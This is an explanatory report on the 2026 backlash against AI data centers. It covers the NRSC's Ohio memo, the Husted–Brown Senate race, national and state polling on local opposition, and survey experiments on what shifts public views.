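# The public backlash against AI data centers in the 2026 US midterms

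## The Republican memo and the building boom behind it

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software, including artificial intelligence (AI) models. In 2026 the rapid construction of these buildings became an issue in the US midterms, the elections for Congress and many state offices held halfway through a president's term. Opponents objected to the data centers' size, their use of electricity and water, their effect on utility bills and how few permanent jobs they bring.

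On August 18, 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the US Senate, warned AI companies in a private memo headlined "Ohio Data Center Risk" that this hostility was costing the party a seat in Ohio. Isenstadt (2026) made the memo public the next day in *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive*, on the news site Axios.

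Governor Mike DeWine appointed Jon Husted, the Republican in the Ohio race, to the Senate in 2025 to replace JD Vance, who had left to become vice president. Because the appointment was temporary, Ohio held a special election in November 2026 for the rest of Vance's term, which runs to January 2029. Husted's opponent was Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had held Ohio's other Senate seat from 2007 to 2025 and lost it in the 2024 election. Republicans held the chamber by six seats, and Democrats had little hope of taking it without Ohio, according to The Times Leader's *Data centers front and center in Ohio Senate race* (2026).

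Husted's previous job left him open to attack. He had courted the industry for years as DeWine's lieutenant governor, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026), and Brown spent millions of dollars that summer on advertisements calling him the face of data centers. WCPO's *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried about Ohio’s U.S. Senate* says the advertisements were right that Husted had helped bring many of the buildings to Ohio.

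The committee called the race a "dead heat" based on its own private polling, according to ABC News' *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026). It wrote that data centers, more than anything else in the contest, were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", and that Brown kept attacking them because the attack worked. The committee said that a party committee could not repair a whole industry's reputation, and that the companies would have to do it themselves by explaining to Ohioans "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one". It warned that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians around the country would stay away from the next project.

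The memo also recommended a message. According to the passage quoted in Downs (2026), *How Will Data Centers Affect Ohio's Elections?*, Americans overwhelmingly prefer a Republican who would allow data centers only where residents approve them in a local vote, and only if they pay for their own power and water, to a Democrat who would stop construction altogether and let China win the AI race. But Husted's opponent, Brown, had not called for a halt to construction, The Times Leader's reporter noted in September, and both men thought that technology companies should pay for the power their data centers use. Brown's campaign also told Downs that Ohioans should decide whether data centers are built in their own communities.

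Evidence of several kinds bears on three claims in the memo:

- Data centers were the main weight on Husted.
- Voters' perceptions were the problem, and the companies could fix them.
- Unless they did so quickly, the campaign against data centers would spread far beyond Ohio.

The committee was in a good position to know what was hurting its candidate, but it was also asking for help, so it had a reason to blame the industry rather than Husted or President Donald Trump. Brown's campaign manager told Downs that Husted was begging corporate friends to bail him out. Trump agreed with the committee about perceptions. ABC News reported that at a White House event on August 19 he conceded that data centers could use "a little public relations help", but thought any mayor or governor should want one. The committee's recommended message went further than public relations, because a local vote and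 a duty to pay for power would change the terms on which companies build.

The backlash had already begun to spread beyond Ohio. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had previously embraced data centers, but Isenstadt reported that he signed an executive order restricting their development on August 18, the date on the memo.

### The polls that August

A Fox News poll published on August 13 showed Brown leading Husted by 53% to 45%, the same margin as in the network's June poll, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sherrod Brown leads Jon Husted in Ohio Senate poll*. Inflation was the top issue, named by 40% of voters, according to the network's own report, *Economic anxiety and candidate concerns define Ohio Senate race* (Blanton, 2026).

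The June poll surveyed 1,015 registered voters, which gives a margin of error of 3 points on each candidate's share and about 6 points on the gap between them. A tied race would seldom produce an 8-point lead, and very seldom two in a row, unless both samples were skewed toward the same candidate. The election analyst Charlie Cook thought the June result was sound and wrote that private polls for both parties showed much the same thing. Political Wire's *Ohio Poll Could Portend Trouble for Republicans* (2026) excerpted his column.

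Other pollsters had found a closer contest. AARP (2026), the advocacy group for older Americans, had Brown ahead by 48% to 45% in June. WYSU's *New poll shows races for Ohio governor and U.S. Senate* (2026) reported a dead heat in April. A year before the memo, Husted led by 50% to 44% in the Emerson College survey behind the Ohio Manufacturers’ Association's *Poll Shows Husted Leading Brown by Six, Ramaswamy Over Acton by Ten* (2025). The committee's description could have been accurate, but it was optimistic for Husted compared with the range of polls. This may have been deliberate, since companies have more reason to help a candidate who can still win.

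The 40% who named inflation do not necessarily refute the memo. In the June questionnaire, which the network published in full as Fox News' *Ohio Senate and Governor* (2026), interviewers asked which of eight issues would matter most to the respondent's Senate vote. Data centers were not among the eight, and 43% chose "Inflation and high prices." A respondent who was furious about an electricity bill and blamed data centers for raising it, a connection Brown's advertisements made, would probably have chosen that answer too.

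Later in the same interview, Fox News asked Ohioans whether they would favor or oppose building a data center in their area to support AI. Of all respondents, 65% were opposed, including 41% who were strongly opposed, and 32% were in favor. The question didn't measure how much the issue weighed in their votes, which pollsters call its salience, and the memo's first claim depends on that.

The June figures also point to other problems for Husted. Trump had carried Ohio by more than 10 points in 2024, but 57% of the state's voters now viewed him unfavorably, and 46% were extremely or very concerned that Husted was too close to him. Brown was also popular in his own right, with 68% of his supporters describing their vote as mainly for him and 30% as mainly against Husted. The same respondents split almost evenly on the governorship, with 50% for the Democrat Amy Acton and 49% for the Republican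 Vivek Ramaswamy, so something particular to the Senate race also mattered. Data centers might account for part of the difference between the two races, as might Brown himself.

Husted therefore trailed Brown by 8 points both at the start of June, before most of Brown's summer advertising, and in August. The unchanged margin does not show that the advertisements hurt Husted, though they may have kept Brown's lead from shrinking.

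One survey from the days after the memo supports a milder version of the committee's claim. Navigator Research, a polling project aligned with Democrats, questioned Ohioans from August 18 to 29. *All Eyes on Corruption in the Buckeye State* (Smedley and Tang, 2026) reports that corruption and costs tied as their top priority, but that data centers and rising utility rates ranked higher as concerns in Ohio than in the other battleground states Navigator polled.

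### What AI changed

Data centers existed before the AI boom, storing cloud files and company backups, streaming videos and running websites. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a public policy research center in New York, attributes their growth over the past five to ten years to cloud storage, cryptocurrency and generative AI, and their growth over the past two years to generative AI in particular.

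AI needs computing power, first to train a model on huge quantities of data and then to run it each time someone uses it. The computers use electricity and give off heat, so operators use more electricity, and often water, to cool them. The largest sites, known as hyperscale data centers, each use as much electricity as 100,000 homes, according to *Quick Facts*, a leaflet from the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state agency that represents households in utility cases. Data centers across the country used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, which was about 4% of all US electricity and roughly what the whole of Ohio used that year.

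The Consumers' Counsel expects the share to reach 9% by 2030. In March, Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, cited a steeper projection to state utility regulators, a rise from around 5% to 12% within three years (Blumenthal, 2026, *Letters from Ranking Member Blumenthal to Public Utility Commissions*). He gave the example of Hyperion, a Meta project whose data centers will each draw up to 5 gigawatts at full demand, as much as nearly four million homes.

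Isenstadt reported that more than 4,000 data centers were operating in the United States, with over 3,000 more proposed or in progress. Ohio has more than 200, ranking fifth among the states according to the Consumers' Counsel and sixth in the ranking Downs used. Downs reported that another 80 could open there by 2030. These figures count sites regardless of size, so a modest server building counts the same as a campus the size of Hyperion.

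Totals for planned projects should be discounted further. AEP Ohio, one of the state's large electric utilities, had a list of projects seeking 30,000 megawatts of new service before state regulators approved new terms. Under those terms, a large new data center must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, for up to 12 years, even if it uses less. The list then shrank by more than four-fifths, to 5,642 megawatts, according to the Ohio House's *Will President Trump’s ratepayer protection pledges tame rising electric bills*. Some developers may have had real projects that the new terms made too expensive, but many had probably reserved power for data centers they weren't sure they would build.

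### How a project gets approved

No single authority in Ohio approves or rejects data centers. A developer needs land, permission to use it, power and, usually, a tax deal, and may pursue all of them at once.

Developers negotiate for land first because the other negotiations depend on its location. Large sites need room for several buildings and access to high-voltage transmission lines. If local law reserves the land for farming or housing, the developer asks for a rezoning, a change in the uses allowed there. In Ohio, city council members, township trustees and county commissioners decide these requests, and residents who oppose a project can press them to refuse.

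To get power, the developer applies to the local utility for a certain number of megawatts. The utility often has to build or upgrade transmission lines and substations before it can connect the site. All kinds of customers have historically shared the cost of that work, which is why the Consumers' Counsel took part in the case over AEP Ohio's terms. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement that set those terms.

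Ohio exempts data center equipment from sales tax, and local governments can attract a project by reducing or waiving its property tax, which is called an abatement. In June, the Buckeye Institute (2026), a free-market think tank in Columbus, urged Ohio legislators to keep the exemption but scrutinize the abatements. By then, DeWine had paused the exemption for new data centers.

Much of this bargaining takes place out of public view. *Economic Development*, part of a guide by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes widespread use of nondisclosure agreements, under which officials promise to keep a company's plans confidential. Residents may then learn of a project only when its main terms are settled. The NRSC's preferred policy, a local vote on every data center, would have given residents a say in decisions usually left to elected officials.

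### Why Ohio

Most of Ohio's data centers are in the center of the state, around Columbus. The Consumers' Counsel attributes this to available land, access to transmission lines and closeness to the people who use the services. Meta and Vantage have projects in New Albany, a Columbus suburb. Tax breaks from Governor DeWine's administration also helped, and after the memo leaked, DeWine still defended data centers as valuable to Ohio's economy.

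By 2026 developers were also building well away from Columbus, and on a different scale. The Ports Pike project is on federal land in Pike County, in southern Ohio. SB Energy, an energy developer, will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for 20 years. Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI models run on, is investing $1.5 billion, and the US Department of Energy is a partner. The federal role makes the project unusual, since a company ordinarily has to ask a township to rezone a farm.

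The Times Leader reported that the site will draw 8 gigawatts, about the output of eight large power plants. By Blumenthal's conversion, that could power more than six million homes, and it exceeds the total left on AEP Ohio's shortened list. The project could bring $120 million in community investment and 35,000 jobs through 2032, a period that includes construction. OpenAI's involvement became public on Monday, August 17, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that local people would feel the benefits. The NRSC's memo to the AI companies is dated August 18.

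## What opinion polls found

In June, 65% of Ohio voters told Fox News that they would oppose a data center in their area. Gallup (2026) also found majority opposition nationally when it telephoned 1,000 adults from March 2 to 18 and asked whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". It found that 71% were opposed, 48% strongly, and 27% were in favor, 7% strongly. The margin of error is 4 points.

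In the same interviews, Gallup asked about a nuclear power plant in nearly the same words, and 53% opposed it. Opposition to a nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. The comparison is slightly unfair to data centers, because the nuclear question mentioned electricity for the country, which everybody uses, while the data center question mentioned only AI. But data centers also came last among ten kinds of development, behind power plants, office complexes and shopping malls, in a poll of Americans by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a nonprofit, and the consulting firm Public First. In that poll, 26% supported data centers and 46% opposed them, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026).

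The difference between 71% and 46% probably owes something to the answers on offer. Gallup's respondents had to pick a side or volunteer that they had no opinion, and hardly any did. Other polls left more people in the middle:

- A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people, which closed on June 8, found 57% opposed to a data center in their community and 14% comfortable with one, according to Volcovici and Lange, in *Americans wary of AI-driven data center boom, Reuters/Ipsos poll shows*.
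- The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adult citizens from June 16 to July 19. It found 61% opposed, 14% in support and 25% neither, as reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).
- A survey by Caltech let people answer "Not Sure", and more than a quarter did, but over 60% were still opposed.

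The Reuters/Ipsos and Annenberg polls found about half as much support as Gallup's, but opposition was only 10 to 14 points lower. This suggests that much of the 27% support in Gallup's poll was probably weak.

### The rise since 2025

Figures from November 2026 alone range from 57%, in Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, to 76%, in two television networks' exit polls collected in *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). Comparing an early figure from one pollster with a later figure from another could therefore suggest a shift in opinion even if nobody had changed their mind. Four pollsters, however, asked the same question more than once.

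Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) covers three national surveys of registered voters, the latest with 2,702 people. When Heatmap, a climate news outlet, began polling on data centers in August 2025, 43% of respondents were in support and 42% were opposed. By May 2026, support had fallen to 21% and opposition had risen to 71%, according to Pluribus News. Heatmap's August 2026 survey of 2,045 registered voters found 75% opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Politico's *Poll* (2026) asked about a data center within three miles of the respondent's home.

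| Pollster | First reading | Middle reading | Latest reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change Research, local area | 26% (March 2025) | 52% (December 2025) | 65% (April 2026) |
| Heatmap, near home | 42% (August 2025) | 71% (May 2026) | 75% (August 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, local area | 49% (February–March 2026) | | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Politico, within three miles | 28% (January 2026) | | 50% (October 2026) |

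*Share opposed to a data center, by pollster*

Opposition rose by roughly two and a half to three points a month in all four series, although its level differed among them. The first two series are not fully independent, because Embold Research, which conducts Heatmap's surveys, is an arm of Change Research. But the Annenberg center and Politico each used a different survey company and found a similar rate of increase.

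In March 2025, 65% of voters told Change Research that they supported building data centers across the United States, but most had heard little or nothing about construction in their own communities. Their opinions may therefore have been easy to change.

Change Research's poll of December 2025, eight months before the NRSC's memo, found that a majority already opposed local data centers. Brown's advertisements came after the poll and were aimed at Ohio, so they cannot explain a national shift. The memo's third claim predicted that politicians outside Ohio would take up the campaign against data centers. Those politicians could appeal to public opinion that had already turned against data centers nationwide.

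### Distance from home

In October, Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about building data centers in the country, in their state and in their own town. Voters split evenly, 40% to 40%, on building them in the country, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town, according to Lundry. So at least a quarter of these voters would oppose a data center in their town but don't oppose building them in the country.

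The Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh the* (2026) reports a late-September survey of 1,004 New Jersey adults. It found that 72% opposed a data center in their own town or city, 64% opposed one in a neighboring county, and 62% opposed one in the state generally. Strong opposition fell more, from 54% to 42% to 39%. Most of each drop was between the respondent's own town or city and a neighboring county.

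Some people accept data centers in general but oppose them nearby, an attitude often called "not in my backyard", or NIMBY. It accounts for part of the opposition in 2026, but for little of the growth. In Change Research's surveys, opposition to building data centers nationally rose 39 points between March 2025 and April 2026, from 14% to 53%. Opposition to building them in the respondent's local area also rose 39 points, and opposition to building them near the respondent's home rose about 33 points, from 40% to 73% or 74%. If voters had objected only to data centers near them, the national figure would have stayed low.

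Other polls found broad resistance to the building boom itself. In a poll conducted by The Inquirer, The New York Times and Siena University from August 17 to 21, six in ten likely voters in Pennsylvania did not want the United States to build data centers for AI (The Inquirer, *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds*, 2026). In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% disagreed that building data centers at a rapid pace was mainly a good thing, although some of them may have objected only to the pace.

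Opposition seems to depend less on where people live than on where a pollster asks them to imagine the data center. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the Annenberg surveys, said that people near proposed sites and people far from them were equally opposed, according to WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*. He concluded that the rise was not NIMBYism. That fits the Change Research figures, but it doesn't invalidate the New Jersey results, in which the same person gave different answers for different places.

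Few opponents knew of a data center nearby. Fortune (2026) reported in June that 8% of Americans were sure they lived near one and another 15% thought they might, while the Pew Research Center had estimated that 38% lived within five miles of one, so many people evidently live near a data center without noticing it. Most opponents were therefore not describing their own experience of a neighboring data center, which gives some support to the memo's second claim, that the trouble lay in perceptions. Those perceptions could still be accurate, since a household can pay for a power line that serves a data center it cannot see.

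### Who is opposed

Democrats are the most opposed, but at least half of Republicans are also opposed in the national polls that report a figure for the party as a whole.

| Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, March | 75% | 74% | 63% |
| Change Research, April | 73–76% | | 53–55% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June | two-thirds | | half |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 69% | 53% | 54% |

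*Share opposed to a data center in their area or community, by party*

Republican support for local data centers had fallen quickly. In Change Research's December 2025 survey, 47% of voters who leaned Republican still supported building in their local area. By October 2026, even voters who identified with Trump's MAGA movement were more likely to oppose a data center within 10 miles of home (40%) than to support one (29%), according to a CNBC poll reported in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Democrats were more united, with 80% opposed and 4% in support. Republican candidates such as Husted therefore faced an issue that divided their own party's voters but not their opponents'.

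In Gallup's poll, 76% of women and 68% of men opposed an AI data center, including 55% of women and 43% of men who were strongly opposed. The gap was much wider for a nuclear plant, which 67% of women and 38% of men opposed.

Polls differ on whether opposition varies by age. Gallup found no meaningful difference, with 74% of adults under 35 and 69% of those 55 and over opposed. The Annenberg survey found opposition highest among adults under 30, at 70%, and lowest among those 65 and older, at 57%. In the Pennsylvania poll, eight in ten of the youngest likely voters were opposed. Gallup's age groups contained only a few hundred people each, so it could easily have missed a gap the size of Annenberg's. Most younger people opposed data centers even though they are usually the first to welcome a new technology and, in New Jersey, were the heaviest users of AI.

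Gallup found opposition of 76% in the Midwest, 75% in the South, 68% in the East and 63% in the West. Each regional figure could be off by about 8 points, so the ranking is uncertain. Urban, suburban and rural residents gave similar answers. These figures don't suggest that Ohio is unusually hostile. Fox News found 65% opposition there, which is below Gallup's figure for the Midwest, though Fox News polled registered voters and Gallup polled adults generally.

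### The reasons people give

In April, Gallup asked members of its web panel to explain their position in their own words. Half of opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five were concerned about local quality of life, for example because of traffic or other uses they wanted for the land. A similar share mentioned costs, such as higher utility bills or the use of taxpayers' money. Supporters mostly talked about the economy, and 55% mentioned jobs.

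Utility bills, which were central to Brown's advertising, look less important in answers to Gallup's open question than in polls that ask about them directly. When Change Research asked about the effect of data centers' electricity use on energy prices, 65% of voters said they were very concerned. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% were worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares among Republicans, Democrats and independents. A direct question reminds people of a worry they might not have mentioned, and agreeing is easy. But Gallup respondents who wrote "energy" may have been thinking of their electricity bills. The true importance of bills probably lies between the two kinds of result.

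Asking people to choose between worries partly remedies this. In slides from its survey with the technology foundation, Public First (2026) reports that resources and costs ranked highest when respondents had to choose. When asked what sort of data center they would prefer, people gave more weight to its water use than to the number of permanent jobs.

Gallup also found that 78% of people who worried about the quality of the environment opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who didn't. The gap was much smaller for worry about the availability and affordability of energy, with 73% of those who worried opposed, compared with 65% of those who didn't.

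Many people do blame data centers for the bills they already pay. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Many Americans hold utility companies responsible for their rising home energy bills*, analyzed a Pew survey from March 16 to 22, in which 1,753 adults answered questions about home energy. Three-quarters said their costs had gone up in the last few years. Pew asked this group for the reasons:

- 64% said that utility companies wanting to make more money was a major reason.
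- 43% said the same of data centers using more energy, and 26% were not sure about data centers.
- 40% named the cost of updating or expanding the grid.

The 43% amounts to about a third of all adults, because pollsters asked the question only of people whose costs had risen. Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to blame data centers. Respondents still blamed utilities most, and some may see utilities and data centers as partners, since a utility earns money by building lines for a data center.

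As opposition to AI data centers has grown, more voters have come to blame them for rising household electricity prices. Tampa Free Press' *Lights Out?* reports that 69% of voters did so in a Morning Consult poll, up 15 points from October 2025, when voters blamed data centers less than any other factor listed. The poll did not test whether data centers actually raised prices.

### What people had heard

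In its memo, the NRSC wanted the companies to explain data centers to the public, which assumes that people would be less hostile if they heard more. A Pew survey of 8,512 adults, conducted from January 20 to 26, allows a first check of that assumption. Pew told respondents that data centers power streaming services and online banking as well as AI, and asked how much they had heard or read about them (Pew Research Center, 2026). A quarter had heard a lot, half a little and a quarter nothing at all.

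Pew then asked the 6,715 people who had heard something whether data centers were mostly good or mostly bad for five things. For three of them the answers were lopsided:

| Effect on | Mostly good | Mostly bad | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The environment | 6% | 53% | 22% |
| Home energy costs | 8% | 50% | 28% |
| Quality of life nearby | 8% | 40% | 29% |
| Local jobs | 34% | 20% | 23% |
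| Local tax revenue | 31% | 16% | 36% |

*Views among adults who had heard at least a little about data centers, January 2026*

Jobs and taxes are the natural subjects for an industry campaign, and opinion on both was already more positive than negative. Many people weren't sure and might still have been persuaded.

*How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who had heard a lot about data centers were more negative on every item than people who had heard a little. The share calling data centers mostly bad for home energy costs was 67% among those who had heard a lot and 42% among those who had heard a little. The corresponding shares were 63% and 48% for the environment, 51% and 35% for quality of life, 26% and 16% for jobs, and 23% and 13% for tax revenue.

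The best-informed people were not the least hostile, and opposition grew as data centers became better known. These findings count against the idea that ignorance was the main cause of the hostility, but they don't show that learning about data centers turns people against them.

Some people may have heard a lot about data centers because they already disliked a proposed one and so had a reason to attend hearings and read about it. Hearing a lot also doesn't mean knowing a lot. News coverage tends to follow disputes, and a person could read a lot of it and still have the facts wrong. In a June CBS News poll, few Americans claimed to know a lot about data centers (*More oppose than favor data centers in their area*).

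People who had heard a lot were also less likely to answer "not sure", so they may simply have had more opinions of every kind, including favorable ones. Gramlich and colleagues give only the share of negative answers for each group, which leaves that possibility open.

Finally, the two groups differ in makeup. Men, college graduates and people in upper-income households were more likely to have heard a lot. Those differences are unlikely to explain the result, because in Gallup's poll men were less opposed than women, and education and income made no meaningful difference. Political commitment is a more likely explanation. Among liberal Democrats, 66% called data centers mostly bad for the environment, compared with 38% of moderate and conservative Democrats. If liberal Democrats also follow the subject more closely, their politics could account for some of the gap.

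A researcher could separate these explanations only by choosing at random who gets the information. Pew's result does suggest that more publicity of the kind people had already seen would not have helped the companies.

### Fear of AI and of losing work

Some of the hostility to data centers may come from fear of losing work to AI. Voters seldom get to vote on AI, but they can object to a data center. Volcovici and Lange connect job fears to this hostility in their account of the Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which half of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work.

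Negative views of AI and of data centers are both common. In April, Stockton University's *AI and Data Centers* (2026) asked 642 registered voters in New Jersey about both. It found that 74% thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates, and 41% expected it to make their own lives worse. It also found that 49% thought data centers harmed the communities around them, and 56% would support a ban in their town. These totals do not show whether the same people held both views.

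In the Rutgers-Eagleton poll, the groups that were most negative about AI were also the most negative about data centers. 52% of Democrats thought AI was bad for jobs, compared with 24% of Republicans, and 14% of Democrats would support a data center in their town, compared with 34% of Republicans. Adults under 35 were the most negative about AI's effect on jobs and the most opposed to data centers in the state. Still, party and age could influence both opinions separately. For instance, Democrats worry more about the environment, which would make them less likely to support data centers even if they had no view of AI.

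The Annenberg surveys are the best evidence that growing fear of AI does not explain the growing opposition to data centers. Local opposition rose by 12 points in four months, but views of AI barely changed. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, which is not a statistically significant change. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%.

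A second Annenberg result makes it less likely that people opposed data centers mainly because they already feared AI and had learned what the centers were for. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. Yet 64% of nonusers and 60% of the heaviest users opposed a local data center. If views of AI were the main reason for opposition, a 25-point difference in those views should have produced more than a 4-point difference in opposition. The CNBC poll found something similar among MAGA supporters. Nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI, about twice as many as favored a pause, but only 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of home.

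In April, Change Research told some voters that data centers power technologies such as AI, and told others only that they store information and process data. National opposition was 55% with the mention of AI and 51% without it, and local opposition hardly differed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because by then many voters would have thought of AI without a reminder. Gallup's open question had no such prompt. Only a small share of opponents did not mention resources, pollution, quality of life or costs, and most of that group gave a concern about AI.

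In November 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans whether they would support or oppose having a car factory, a petrochemical plant, a large e-commerce warehouse or a data center nearby. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, concluded that people judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects, "as a mix of benefits and burdens", according to Harvard University's Salata Institute. Americans were more concerned about AI's environmental impact in September 2026 than a year earlier, according to a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research and the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

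Together, the polls suggest that most opponents object to data centers because of the effects they expect the buildings to have. Fear for jobs is harder to rule out as a reason than a general dislike of AI. Levendusky noted that heavy AI users are optimistic about AI but not about its effect on jobs, so they may oppose data centers for the same reason as people who never use AI. A poll could test this by comparing opposition to data centers among people who fear for their jobs and people who don't. Volcovici and Lange give the totals for job fears and for local opposition, but not the overlap between them.

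## What changes people's answers

The NRSC believed that AI companies could reduce hostility to data centers by explaining them better. Pew found that the people who had heard the most about data centers were the most negative, but this doesn't show whether the NRSC was right, because those people chose what to read. A survey experiment removes that choice by randomly assigning respondents to groups, giving each group a different wording, fact or argument, and asking every group the same question. The groups will be alike on average in party, age and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, what they were given caused the difference.

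In April, Change Research tested whether mentioning AI in a question changed voters' answers, and found a 4-point gap in national opposition to data centers between the two versions. If half of the 2,702 voters saw each version, chance alone could produce a gap nearly that large, so mentioning AI had a small effect at most.

There are few such experiments on data centers. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, describes research on public opinion about data centers as limited. More often, pollsters compare answers to two separate questions. Those questions may differ in several ways at once, and respondents who hear both can notice what changed and react to the contrast.

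### Facts and arguments

Some commentators think people object to data centers' water use because they don't know how much water other activities use. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, tested this idea in Caltech's December 2025 survey of 2,247 registered voters. Everyone read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in one month to train an AI model. One-third of the voters read nothing more, another third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven typical golf courses for a month, and the rest also read that the electricity would run 100,000 homes or a new aluminum smelter for a month.

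All three groups then said whether they would support a hyperscale data center in their local area. The comparisons "made little difference" to their answers.

This is the most direct American test of the memo's second claim, and the result is discouraging for the companies. But each group contained about 750 people, so the experiment could have missed an effect of about 5 points. The comparisons were also not very reassuring, since the electricity for 100,000 homes sounds like a lot, and a company would choose more flattering facts.

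The Rainey Center, a policy organization that favors building data centers, chose more favorable facts. Its *Data Centers* (2026) reports a May survey in which 1,010 registered voters learned, among other things, that many data centers fill their cooling systems once and reuse the water for up to ten years. Afterwards, 37% said this made them more supportive and 6% said it made them less so. The center concluded that opposition rests on misinformation that "crumbles when voters get the facts."

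| What voters heard | More supportive minus less supportive |
| --- | --- |
| Critics have spread lies, and new data centers bring their own power and recycle water | +37 |
| Taxes on data centers lower their neighbors' property taxes | +36 |
| Construction creates blue-collar jobs | +35 |
| A local project would bring grid upgrades that benefit all residents | +33 |
| Many data centers reuse their cooling water for up to ten years | +31 |
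| Without investment in data centers, China will win the AI race | +30 |
| Companies often pay for local infrastructure and charities and bring jobs | +28 |
| Without American data centers, family photos and passwords will be stored in China | +24 |
| Technology companies must build their own power supply | +22 |

*Effect of statements on support for data centers, as voters described it themselves, May 2026*

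These figures don't support the center's conclusion. A firm opponent can feel somewhat more supportive and still be opposed, and the center did not compare these voters with a group that had heard nothing. After the statement about water, 57% reported no change or weren't sure. The voters also heard no reply from the other side. Meanwhile, public opinion was moving the other way. Voters who would prioritize local concerns about electricity and water outnumbered those who would make it easier to build in the United States by 10 points in February and 20 points in May.

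Telling people that a local data center supports AI does not seem to increase overall support for it. Escalent's *Data Centers Have an AI Problem* (2026) covers a market research firm's March survey of 3,417 people in 13 states, including Ohio. Asked how they would react to learning that a local data center supported AI, 26% said they would be more supportive, 25% said less supportive, and 43% said it would make no difference.

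Data centers are more popular for uses other than AI. In August, according to ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), 42% supported building more of them for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, and 24% opposed it. For training AI models, 31% supported building more and 33% opposed it. A company that builds data centers for AI could not honestly make much use of this difference. When Change Research left AI out of its description of data centers, people's answers changed little.

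The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), a University of Virginia project, gives AI a larger role. The institute ran a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants. It concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of those other facilities, but judge the whole AI industry when they evaluate a data center. Ansolabehere had concluded nearly the opposite from his November 2025 survey. Attitudes may have changed in between, but the Annenberg finding that heavy AI users were almost as opposed as nonusers is hard to reconcile with the institute's view. If the institute is right, a campaign about water and jobs would fail to address much of the opposition.

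Heering and Voeten (2025), in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, tested both an argument and changes to the project, using two kinds of experiment in Germany. Reminding some people of "digital sovereignty", the idea that a country should control its own data and computing, raised support for building data centers only marginally. The other was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge imaginary projects whose features vary at random, so that researchers can isolate each feature's effect.

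A data center's features affected support much more than the reminder did. Support varied substantially with the energy source and the local environmental and economic effects. Germans also preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and this preference was large even compared with the effect of a substantial rise in electricity prices. Americans would not share that preference, but features may well matter much more than such a reminder in the United States too.

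### Changing the project

To change a project in a way that wins support, a developer first needs to know which objection weighs most. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, studied this for Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) describes how 3,034 people saw random pairs drawn from 11 concerns and picked the more worrying one in each pair. A concern of average weight would win about half of its matchups:

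- Higher utility costs for families nearby won 64%.
- Pressure on local governments to give up public land or farmland won 60%.
- Overloaded grids and power outages won 59%.
- The lack of long-term jobs to offset those lost to AI won 58%, as did approval without meaningful input from residents.
- Air pollution from fossil fuels won 51%.

The ranking supports Brown's emphasis on electricity bills, especially as conservatives picked utility costs slightly more often than liberals (67% versus 62%). But the list had no separate item for water use, which Gallup's respondents mentioned as often as energy. The matchups also rank worries without showing how many opponents would change sides if a developer addressed one of them.

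Blue Rose also asked 5,428 people whether they would support a data center near their community, depending on its main energy source. With wind or solar power, 53% supported it and 28% opposed it. With coal or natural gas, 31% supported it and 47% opposed it. Slightly more conservatives supported the fossil-fuel version than opposed it, but they too preferred wind or solar.

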